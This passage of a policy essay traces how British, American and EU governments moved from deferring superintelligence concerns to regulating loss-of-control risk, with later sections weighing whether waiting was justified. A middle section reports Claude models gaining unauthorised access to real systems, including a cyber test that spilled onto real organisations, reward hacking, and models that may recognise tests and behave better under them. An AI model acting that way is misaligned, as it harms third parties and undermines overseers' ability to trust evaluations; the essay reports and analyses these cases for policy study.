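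Their evidence was also less reassuring than their conclusion. Stuart Russell, who had briefed JASON in 2016, told them that language models were not on the direct path to superintelligence but were "a piece of the puzzle". He said the models could not yet make and carry out long-term plans, and he could not be certain that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix this. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, confirmed that there were no agreed warning signs even for catastrophic risks.

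The House of Lords committee called the lack of warning signs an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish a list of such signs as an immediate priority. This is hard to reconcile with confidence about the next decade, because it is difficult to judge how far away a danger is without knowing its warning signs. When the Lords debated the report that November, one peer praised its thoroughness but was "deeply worried" about the pace of development with so little regulation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*.

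### A subject of debate in January 2026

Peers returned to superintelligence on 8 January 2026, after the head of MI5 warned of AI systems that might evade human control. Lord Fairfax asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts expected general AI by 2030, but that there was considerable debate about the timing. He warned that without a shared scientific understanding, governments might underreact to threats or overcorrect at the expense of innovation. He still wanted to regulate most AI at the point of use, through existing regulators.

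Regulating AI at the point of use is poorly suited to a system that might cause harm before anyone uses it. Clement-Jones asked whether this approach gave "a free pass to general AI developers". Leong answered that AI had several layers, from data to models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

Baroness Harding proposed a commission on AI like the one Mary Warnock had led on embryo research, an idea that the Future of Humanity Institute and its allies had put to MPs in 2016. Warnock's committee set a 14-day limit on research with human embryos when scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days, and the limit lasted forty years. Harding thought AI needed a similar commission because the AI Security Institute studied models' behaviour but nobody was responsible for deciding how models should behave.

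Another peer repeated the proposal on 26 January. The minister replied that the institute already collaborated with others on AI's implications for society. She called superintelligence "the subject of ongoing debate", over both its definition and whether it was achievable, according to Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary debates. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, but eighteen months after the election ministers had not published a consultation. The minister declined to speculate about legislation.

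As in 2016, the government deferred judgment because experts disagreed, but it now employed specialists to test the most advanced models and was listening to them.

### From "doomerism" to a tipping point

In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in the UK. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, to support it and seek an international agreement. The government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

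Ministers had not settled on an alternative. On 1 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had to find a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", and he thought there was too much doomerism at Westminster (Politics Home, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026). A week later, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) wrote that the government could not agree on how far rules should go or which risks they should cover.

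Narayan was more specific in his written statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). He said the country must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, act beyond their instructions. Officials were drawing up plans to contain such incidents and considering whether a cyber security bill already before the Lords could cover "loss of control risks", for example by having organisations report near misses. They would also look into ways to verify developers' claims, because the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess their own systems.

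The language changed abruptly on 30 November, when Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI might improve itself without human direction and in ways people could not be sure of controlling. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called for countries to unite behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The European Parliament had asked for almost the same guarantee in 2017.

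The immediate cause was a letter from the AI Security Institute's directors, dated the day before. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that AI companies increasingly used AI to build their next models, and that self-improvement without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. They saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes these passages.

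Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend, and an apparently AI-assisted cyberattack had just taken the work and pensions ministry's services offline. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, with himself in the chair, and four guardrails for an international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
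- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham hopes to agree this "Manchester Compact" while the UK leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The leaders' summit is in November of that year, and he conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. He did not announce a law against superintelligence or a legal duty on developers to let the institute test their models.

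### The US: a threshold, then a race

In May 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the US National Science and Technology Council updated the federal research plan and listed existential risk from general AI, through self-modification or other means, among the remaining long-term risks. The 2016 and 2019 versions had discussed self-modifying systems without mentioning existential risk.

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and learned how software could clone a voice. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and Reed said the film gave the president plenty more to worry about.

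The order's most important provision used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defence, to make companies report to the government on their most powerful models. They had to disclose planned training, protections against theft, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The order's definition of these models listed "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception as one such ability.

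Officials needed a simple way to decide which models to cover, and chose the number of arithmetic operations used to train each one. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, explained the appeal of such a measure in *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?*, a 2023 discussion at the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. He said that advanced AI needs data, talented people and computing power. Anyone can copy data, he argued, and a register of researchers would be oppressive, but the huge data centres used for training are expensive, few and hard to hide.

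For a language model, a common approximation of the number of operations is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of word fragments in its training text. The US threshold was 10²⁶ operations. A model with 100 billion adjustable values would reach it after about 170 trillion word fragments. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen.

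The amount of computing used is at best an indirect measure of a model's danger. Better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. But using the threshold to trigger reporting meant officials did not have to decide whether a model was close to general AI.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House argued that it burdened companies and held back innovation, which does not show that the risk was remote. Three days later Trump made global "dominance" in AI the aim of US policy. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The Commerce Department later renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

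Some of the earlier research agenda survived in *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, which admitted that developers often could not explain why a model had produced a particular output. The plan proposed a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, and wanted the renamed center to test advanced models for national security risks. It justified the research mainly by the need for predictable systems in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The White House had taken a similar position in 2016, but the administration now combined it with a declared race for more powerful AI.

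In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A California law passed that September requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used, to report serious safety incidents. It also counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a possible cause of catastrophe.

A few members of Congress went much further than the administration. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks that included loss of control. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial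 Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise existing AI. Any ban that aims to stop superintelligence before it exists faces this problem, because the warning traits may also appear in useful products. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

The administration remained hostile to new restrictions. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a speaker at a 2016 White House workshop on AI safety, proposed mandatory risk assessments, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build its successor. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies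 they are meant to restrain.

### The EU: from products to systemic risk

The Commission's white paper of February 2020 classed an AI application as high-risk only if both its sector and its intended use were risky. A hospital's diagnostic software could qualify, while its appointment system might not. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act in April 2021 also focused on particular uses. It was not obvious how either text would classify a model that can write a poem, a contract or a computer virus, because such a model has no single intended use.

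After ChatGPT exposed the gap, members of the European Parliament working on the act replied in April 2023 to the open letter calling for a pause. They found the letter unnecessarily alarmist, but took it as a further sign that very powerful AI needed political attention, and called for a global summit. According to a leaked draft discussed at the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung event, they planned to make developers of such models test for foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts. In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement on extinction in her annual address to the Parliament.

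The final AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates general-purpose models separately and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". Recital 110 repeats the Bletchley wording about unintended issues of control almost exactly, and adds the risk of models copying themselves or training other models. Unlike the recital on superhuman AI in the 2017 robotics resolution, it is accompanied by binding articles. These require developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

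| Measure | Training threshold | Main duties | Legal history |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Report training plans, security and test results | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California's 2025 law | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Signed September 2025 |

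The EU's threshold is a tenth of Biden's, so the model with 100 billion adjustable values would cross it after training on about 17 trillion word fragments. A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it has similar abilities.

A code of practice from July 2025, drafted by independent experts for the Commission, sets out how developers can comply. It names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must always assess, along with large-scale manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible causes, including resistance to changes in a model's goals and AI that improves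 AI without human involvement. The expert group on ethics described something very similar in 2018, in the footnote that it later deleted.

Companies must obey the act whether or not they sign the code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the act's timetable, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to demand information, order a model's withdrawal and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

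The Commission has meanwhile become less strict about other AI. In November 2025 it proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The proposal left the duties on systemic risk in place. This reversed the usual priorities, because rules on loss of control would go ahead while rules for recruitment software were delayed.

Von der Leyen also abandoned the view that human-level AI was remote. In May 2025 she said that when the EU negotiated its last budget, it had expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that it now expected this in 2026. A group of scientists later asked her to withdraw the claim because it relied on remarks by the heads of AI companies. Her evidence was about as weak as the evidence the White House council had in 2016 for the opposite forecast.

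### Where the earlier participants ended up

Clement-Jones changed his position most clearly. In 2018 his committee set general AI aside and preferred to leave regulation to existing sector regulators. In January 2026 he told the Lords that voluntary approaches were failing and that the country needed binding legislation "ahead of AGI or superintelligence". In the debate, as reproduced by Parallel Parliament, he did not mention his committee's earlier verdict or say what had changed his mind.

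In 2016 Marietje Schaake tried to delete the sentence about superhuman AI from the European Parliament's robotics report. In 2024 the Commission made her one of the chairs who drafted the EU's code of practice, and she led the group working on how companies should manage risk internally. She may not have come to believe in superintelligence, since a legislator could reject a speculative sentence about robots and still want to know how a company would stop a model it could no longer control.

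Miles Brundage, who had defended "conditional optimism" in his 2018 essay for the European Parliament, later advised OpenAI on its readiness for general AI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading laboratory, nor the world was ready for it.

Jason Matheny, who had co-led the task force behind the 2016 research plan, became head of the research organisation RAND. *Politico* reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft Biden's executive order, including its reporting requirements.

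## Whether the reasons given justified waiting

Governments changed their minds about superintelligence after 2021, but that does not prove they were wrong to wait in 2016. The outcome of a decision does not by itself show whether the reasons for it were good. The case for waiting depends on how far the right policies for present-day AI and for superintelligence overlapped, how much the work on present-day systems helps with stronger ones, and how long it takes to prepare.

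### Policies that depend on the answer

The White House claim that the right policies were almost the same whether or not one feared superintelligence is most persuasive if it is limited to 2016. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations would have covered no model that existed then. A government that feared superintelligence and one that did not might both have hired engineers, paid for research on reliable software and done nothing more.

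Later debates show similar agreement. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) examined the dispute between people who work on present harms such as discrimination and people who work on loss of control. They found that both groups support many of the same policy proposals and worry about design flaws that will be harder to reverse later. But the groups give very different odds of AI escaping control, so they disagree about which regulations are proportionate.

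| Measure | If the fears are justified | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Research on robust, reliable AI | Sensible | Sensible |
| Technical staff in government | Sensible | Sensible |
| Reports of serious incidents | Sensible | Sensible |
| Research on keeping self-modifying AI aligned | Sensible, and best started early | Little reason to fund it |
| Testing before release | For every highly capable model, including for loss of control | For risky uses, such as medical devices |
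| Computing thresholds | Useful for finding powerful models before anyone knows what they can do | Mostly a burden, since rules on particular uses work better |
| International agreements | Essential, because an uncontrolled system could cross borders | Helpful for trade and weapons, but less urgent |

The overlap consists of the first three measures, which are also among the cheapest and least controversial. The value of the other four depends on how likely the fears are to be justified, so officials had to consider that likelihood when deciding on them. The White House argument held only if a single policy was best in both cases, and the table contains no such policy.

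A defender could reply that governments can add the other measures once the danger is closer. This argument is better than the White House's, but it works only for measures that governments can introduce quickly.

Governments that later took the risk seriously adopted measures missing from the earlier documents. None of the 2016–2019 documents proposed a computing threshold or a state institute to test the most powerful models, though the Lords wanted a global summit on norms for narrow AI. By the end of 2023 the US had set such a threshold and the UK had created such an institute, and the EU set its own threshold in 2024.

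Belief in the danger may not explain these measures, because the technology had also changed. Officials who had seen ChatGPT had other reasons to test powerful models, including fraud, cyberattacks and weapons. Biden's lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences had nothing to do with superintelligence. But the EU's code of practice also calls for developers always to assess the risk of losing control of a model, which a government would have no reason to want if it considered this fear baseless.

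Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, defend a more careful version of the White House position. Charlotte Stix coordinated the EU's expert group on AI while she was writing the paper, and Matthijs Maas worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people agree on what to do without settling their disagreement about why. For example, someone worried about criminals and someone worried about superintelligence could both support more caution in publishing AI research that others might misuse. They also suggest rules on military AI, disinformation, and technology that covertly shapes what citizens think.

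Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can fail, for example when the parties settle on a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", instead of a definite policy, such as certification with named safety tests. The EU guidelines' call for regular assessments of long-term concerns had this weakness, and it apparently came to nothing.

An agreement can also break down when circumstances change, because the parties never worked out where their different reasons would lead them to disagree. In 2016 the Future of Life Institute asked the White House for research funding and cooperation among developers, which a sceptic could tolerate. By 2023 those policies no longer suited both sides, and the institute was calling for a pause in developing the most powerful models.

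### What carries over from today's systems

The White House also held that working on visible problems was the best preparation for speculative ones. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) gives this idea some support. They call it a mistake to see near- and long-term issues as disconnected, because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes. They add that people working on present problems could benefit from the forecasting and contingency planning of those who look further ahead.

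If today's choices affect distant outcomes, policymakers have a reason to consider those outcomes when choosing between current policies. For instance, a research agency that can fund only one safety project might choose one whose methods would still work on a much more capable system.

The words "near-term" and "long-term" also hide several separate distinctions. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, identify four:

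- **Capabilities.** Does the concern involve current AI or something much more advanced?
- **Impacts.** Will the effects come soon or far in the future?
- **Certainty.** Do people understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
- **Extremity.** How large might the harm be?

Whether a concern is near-term or long-term is a matter of degree, and it can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. Today's data-hungry products, for example, use existing technology but might change privacy norms for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite the White House report as an example of treating "long-term" concerns and general AI as the same thing. That left little room for intermediate systems such as the AI agents of 2026, which are far more capable than the programs of 2016 but not superintelligent.

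Some sceptics doubted that anyone could do useful work on advanced AI. Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars before anyone had set foot there. If Ng was right, work on present systems was the only preparation available, and the White House had chosen the best option. Checking which later problems were already visible in the systems of 2016 would test whether he was right.

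At least one of the reasons was justified. The cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of removing it is an example of reward hacking, in which a system scores well by a route its designers did not want. In August 2026 Anthropic discussed several incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models' behaviour: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault is close to the cleaning robot's.

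One of these incidents happened during a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 attempts (21 percent), the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The model was running without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so the figure is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

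*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used a hypothetical cleaning robot as its example in 2016, had therefore identified a real problem. Three other incidents began when a misconfigured test environment let the models reach the internet, an ordinary error for which conventional security work is the obvious remedy. These cases are good evidence that near-term safety work is relevant to stronger systems, but poor evidence that it is sufficient, because a leading company's model still had a similar fault ten years after the robot example.

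Other problems were hard to see in the systems of 2016. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, as one limitation of its safety case, the possibility that the company's models recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better than usual, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it normally behaves. This problem does not arise with a number plate reader, which behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.

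In 2014, Nick Bostrom argued that a system with the wrong goals might cooperate while it was weak. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, considers this possibility an increasingly difficult obstacle to evaluating the most advanced models. Even if current models are not behaving this way, the argument counts against the White House's case for waiting, because people who thought about superintelligence foresaw a weakness in testing that work on the products of 2016 would probably not have revealed.

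Outside reviewers also doubt that current methods would be enough for stronger models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

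That is a serious problem for the carry-over argument, which depends on methods that keep working as AI becomes more capable. Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities weakens as the model improves. The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

Anthropic shared extensive unpublished data for a more thorough review, which followed in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

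Readers cannot fully check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since the information might speed up the process METR was assessing. But a government has to decide who should see such evidence, by law or by agreement with the companies, because research on robust software cannot settle that question.

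Voluntary promises are a weak substitute. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

### Waiting while experts disagree

In September 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and that it was therefore no threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume that superintelligence was imminent. Survey data on when superintelligence might arrive cannot settle the disagreement if, as Prunkl and Whittlestone think, it was really about whether work on the risk was important and feasible at the time.

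Waiting has one advantage, which is that governments may learn something. If experts who disagree now will agree in ten years, a government that waits can build the right institution instead of guessing. But waiting only helps if the knowledge comes early enough to use.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government needs seven years to build an institution that can check advanced AI. The institution would be ready in 2023 if work started in 2016, or in 2033 if the government first waited ten years for the experts to agree. The delay matters only if general AI arrives between those dates. If it arrives earlier, neither plan is in time, and if it arrives later, both are.

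Let q be the chance of that, r the chance that general AI would then cause a disaster that the institution could prevent, H the size of the disaster and C the extra cost of starting ten years early. Starting early is worthwhile if

q × r × H > C

or, equivalently, if

q > C/(r × H)

Suppose the early start costs £200 million and the disaster would cost £2 trillion. The typical machine learning researcher surveyed in 2016 gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. If the institution could prevent one such disaster in ten, r is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent, and the threshold is

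£200 million/(0.005 × £2 trillion) = 2 percent

So even a 2 percent chance of arrival in those ten years would make waiting the worse choice. Linear interpolation between that survey's dates gives a chance of about 11 percent, and the earlier survey that the White House cited gives about 22 percent.

But the result depends heavily on the figures. If the institution could prevent only one disaster in a hundred, the threshold rises to 20 percent. An early start is then not worthwhile on the first survey's dates and only just worthwhile on the second's. In this example, disagreement about when general AI will arrive matters less than whether an institution founded so early would do any good.

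Seven years is realistic for some measures but not for others. The UK's AI Safety Institute had tested dozens of models just over two years after its announcement. The EU took six and a half years to go from its white paper on AI to having the power to fine the developers of general-purpose models.

International agreements can take much longer. Stix and Maas recall that the Baruch Plan of 1946, an early attempt at global control of atomic weapons, failed. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of technical and social scientists united to oppose ballistic missile defences. They kept to a few concrete goals and built links with both policymakers and Soviet scientists. Their work led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, 26 years after the Baruch Plan. Biologists moved faster. Concerned about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, they agreed on shared standards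 at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975.

Delaying a testing institute therefore did little harm, but delaying a treaty could do serious harm. A treaty is also among the measures that depend most on whether the fears are justified, so governments could not count on near-term policy to produce one in the meantime.

Governments that delay can lose political opportunities as well as years. In 2021 Stix and Maas warned that AI policy would become more rigid as interests and public perceptions hardened, and that talk of competition and arms races was already spreading. They thought the political mood might shift and make progress much harder. In 2025 the US declared global dominance in AI its aim.

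Kolt (2024) argues that policymakers are responsible for broad, longer-term risks as well as for fairness, privacy and accountability, and cites COVID-19 as proof that overlooking rare catastrophes is harmful. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because officials could study earlier pandemics, while nobody has seen a superintelligence.

### Badly aimed rules and few tools

Defenders of the decision to wait can argue that early rules might have targeted the wrong thing. The best evidence is the EU's draft AI Act of 2021, which did not fit ChatGPT well when OpenAI released it the following year. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) was still advising policymakers on how to identify better regulatory targets for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Rules on superintelligence written in 2016 would probably have described robots, as the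 European Parliament's resolution did.

This is a strong argument against detailed regulation, which the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had also advised against in 2016. It is a much weaker argument against measures that do not require accurate predictions about future technology. An engineer hired by a government in 2016 to study game-playing programs could have moved on to language models. Stix and Maas think rules can last if they neither assume that AI will advance nor become obsolete when it does. A duty to report serious accidents would meet both conditions.

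Officials also had few usable measures. They had no reliable test for loss of control and no agreed signs for when to act. But the White House could have met some of the requests it received without any new technique. It could have set aside 5 percent of AI research funding for safety, or told its subcommittee to consult the groups that already studied long-term risk.

Stix and Maas found few people who firmly believed that money spent on early research would be wasted because future systems would be too different for the research to apply. They thought that research and policy might stay useful for longer than critics assumed. Reward hacking supports their view, since the problem remained after AI companies moved to a completely different kind of system.

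### Present harms and the competition for attention

In October 2016, six days before the White House report appeared, Baum (2016) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many AI researchers had received the focus on superintelligence poorly. They considered it irrelevant at best and, at worst, what Kate Crawford of Microsoft called "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today".

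In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) later called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He thought the more important division was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who care about how it affects society, which would put Crawford and Bostrom on the same side.

AlgorithmWatch's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, made a fuller case in September 2025 for putting accountability first. Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future harms could in theory be complementary. They think the two stop being complementary when people multiply a small probability of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future lives. Even a 1 percent chance then outweighs every present harm, including violations of rights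 that, in their view, nobody should trade against other benefits.

They also object that such probabilities are personal judgments about something unprecedented, not measured frequencies like those of coin flips. They describe a slower route to catastrophe, in which human rights violations weaken democracy until societies can no longer coordinate against existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, but complain that people who worry about the distant future give it far less attention.

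The objection about false precision applies to the lead-time example, because the result depends on a guess about how well an institution would work. The example avoids the objection about unlimited stakes by assigning a finite loss to the disaster. The groups that were worried in 2016 also had not asked for long-term risk to override everything else.

AlgorithmWatch's argument also does not justify waiting, because Müller and Spielkamp want governments to regulate powerful AI now and put robust guardrails in place for an uncertain future. Governments that set superintelligence aside did not reliably do this or become stricter about AI's other dangers. In 2018, for example, the UK government resisted the Lords' demand for AI that can explain its decisions.

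There is little evidence on whether attention to one risk reduces attention to the other. Häggström, who sympathizes mainly with people who worry about loss of control, found two preliminary studies. In 2023 Grunewald compared measures of the attention and resources going to present-day AI ethics before and after that spring's open letters on extinction and a pause. These measures rose substantially over the rest of the year. The letters may not have been the cause, since the release of GPT-4 also drew attention to AI in general.

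In an experiment Friedrich ran the same year, people who had first encountered concerns about AI safety were more willing to support action on present-day ethical problems. Häggström does not consider either study conclusive, but together they do not support the claim that one concern crowds out the other. What people support in an experiment may also differ from how legislators divide their time or donors their money.

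Müller and Spielkamp are more concerned about money and influence. They report that Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, has given $336 million to AI safety research on alignment. This shows an imbalance only if work on accountability received much less. To show that alignment research displaced that work, we would also need to know that the donor would otherwise have funded it. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal fits their concern better, since it would delay rules on high-risk uses but not the duties on loss of control. However, unfinished technical standards were part of the reason for the proposed delay.
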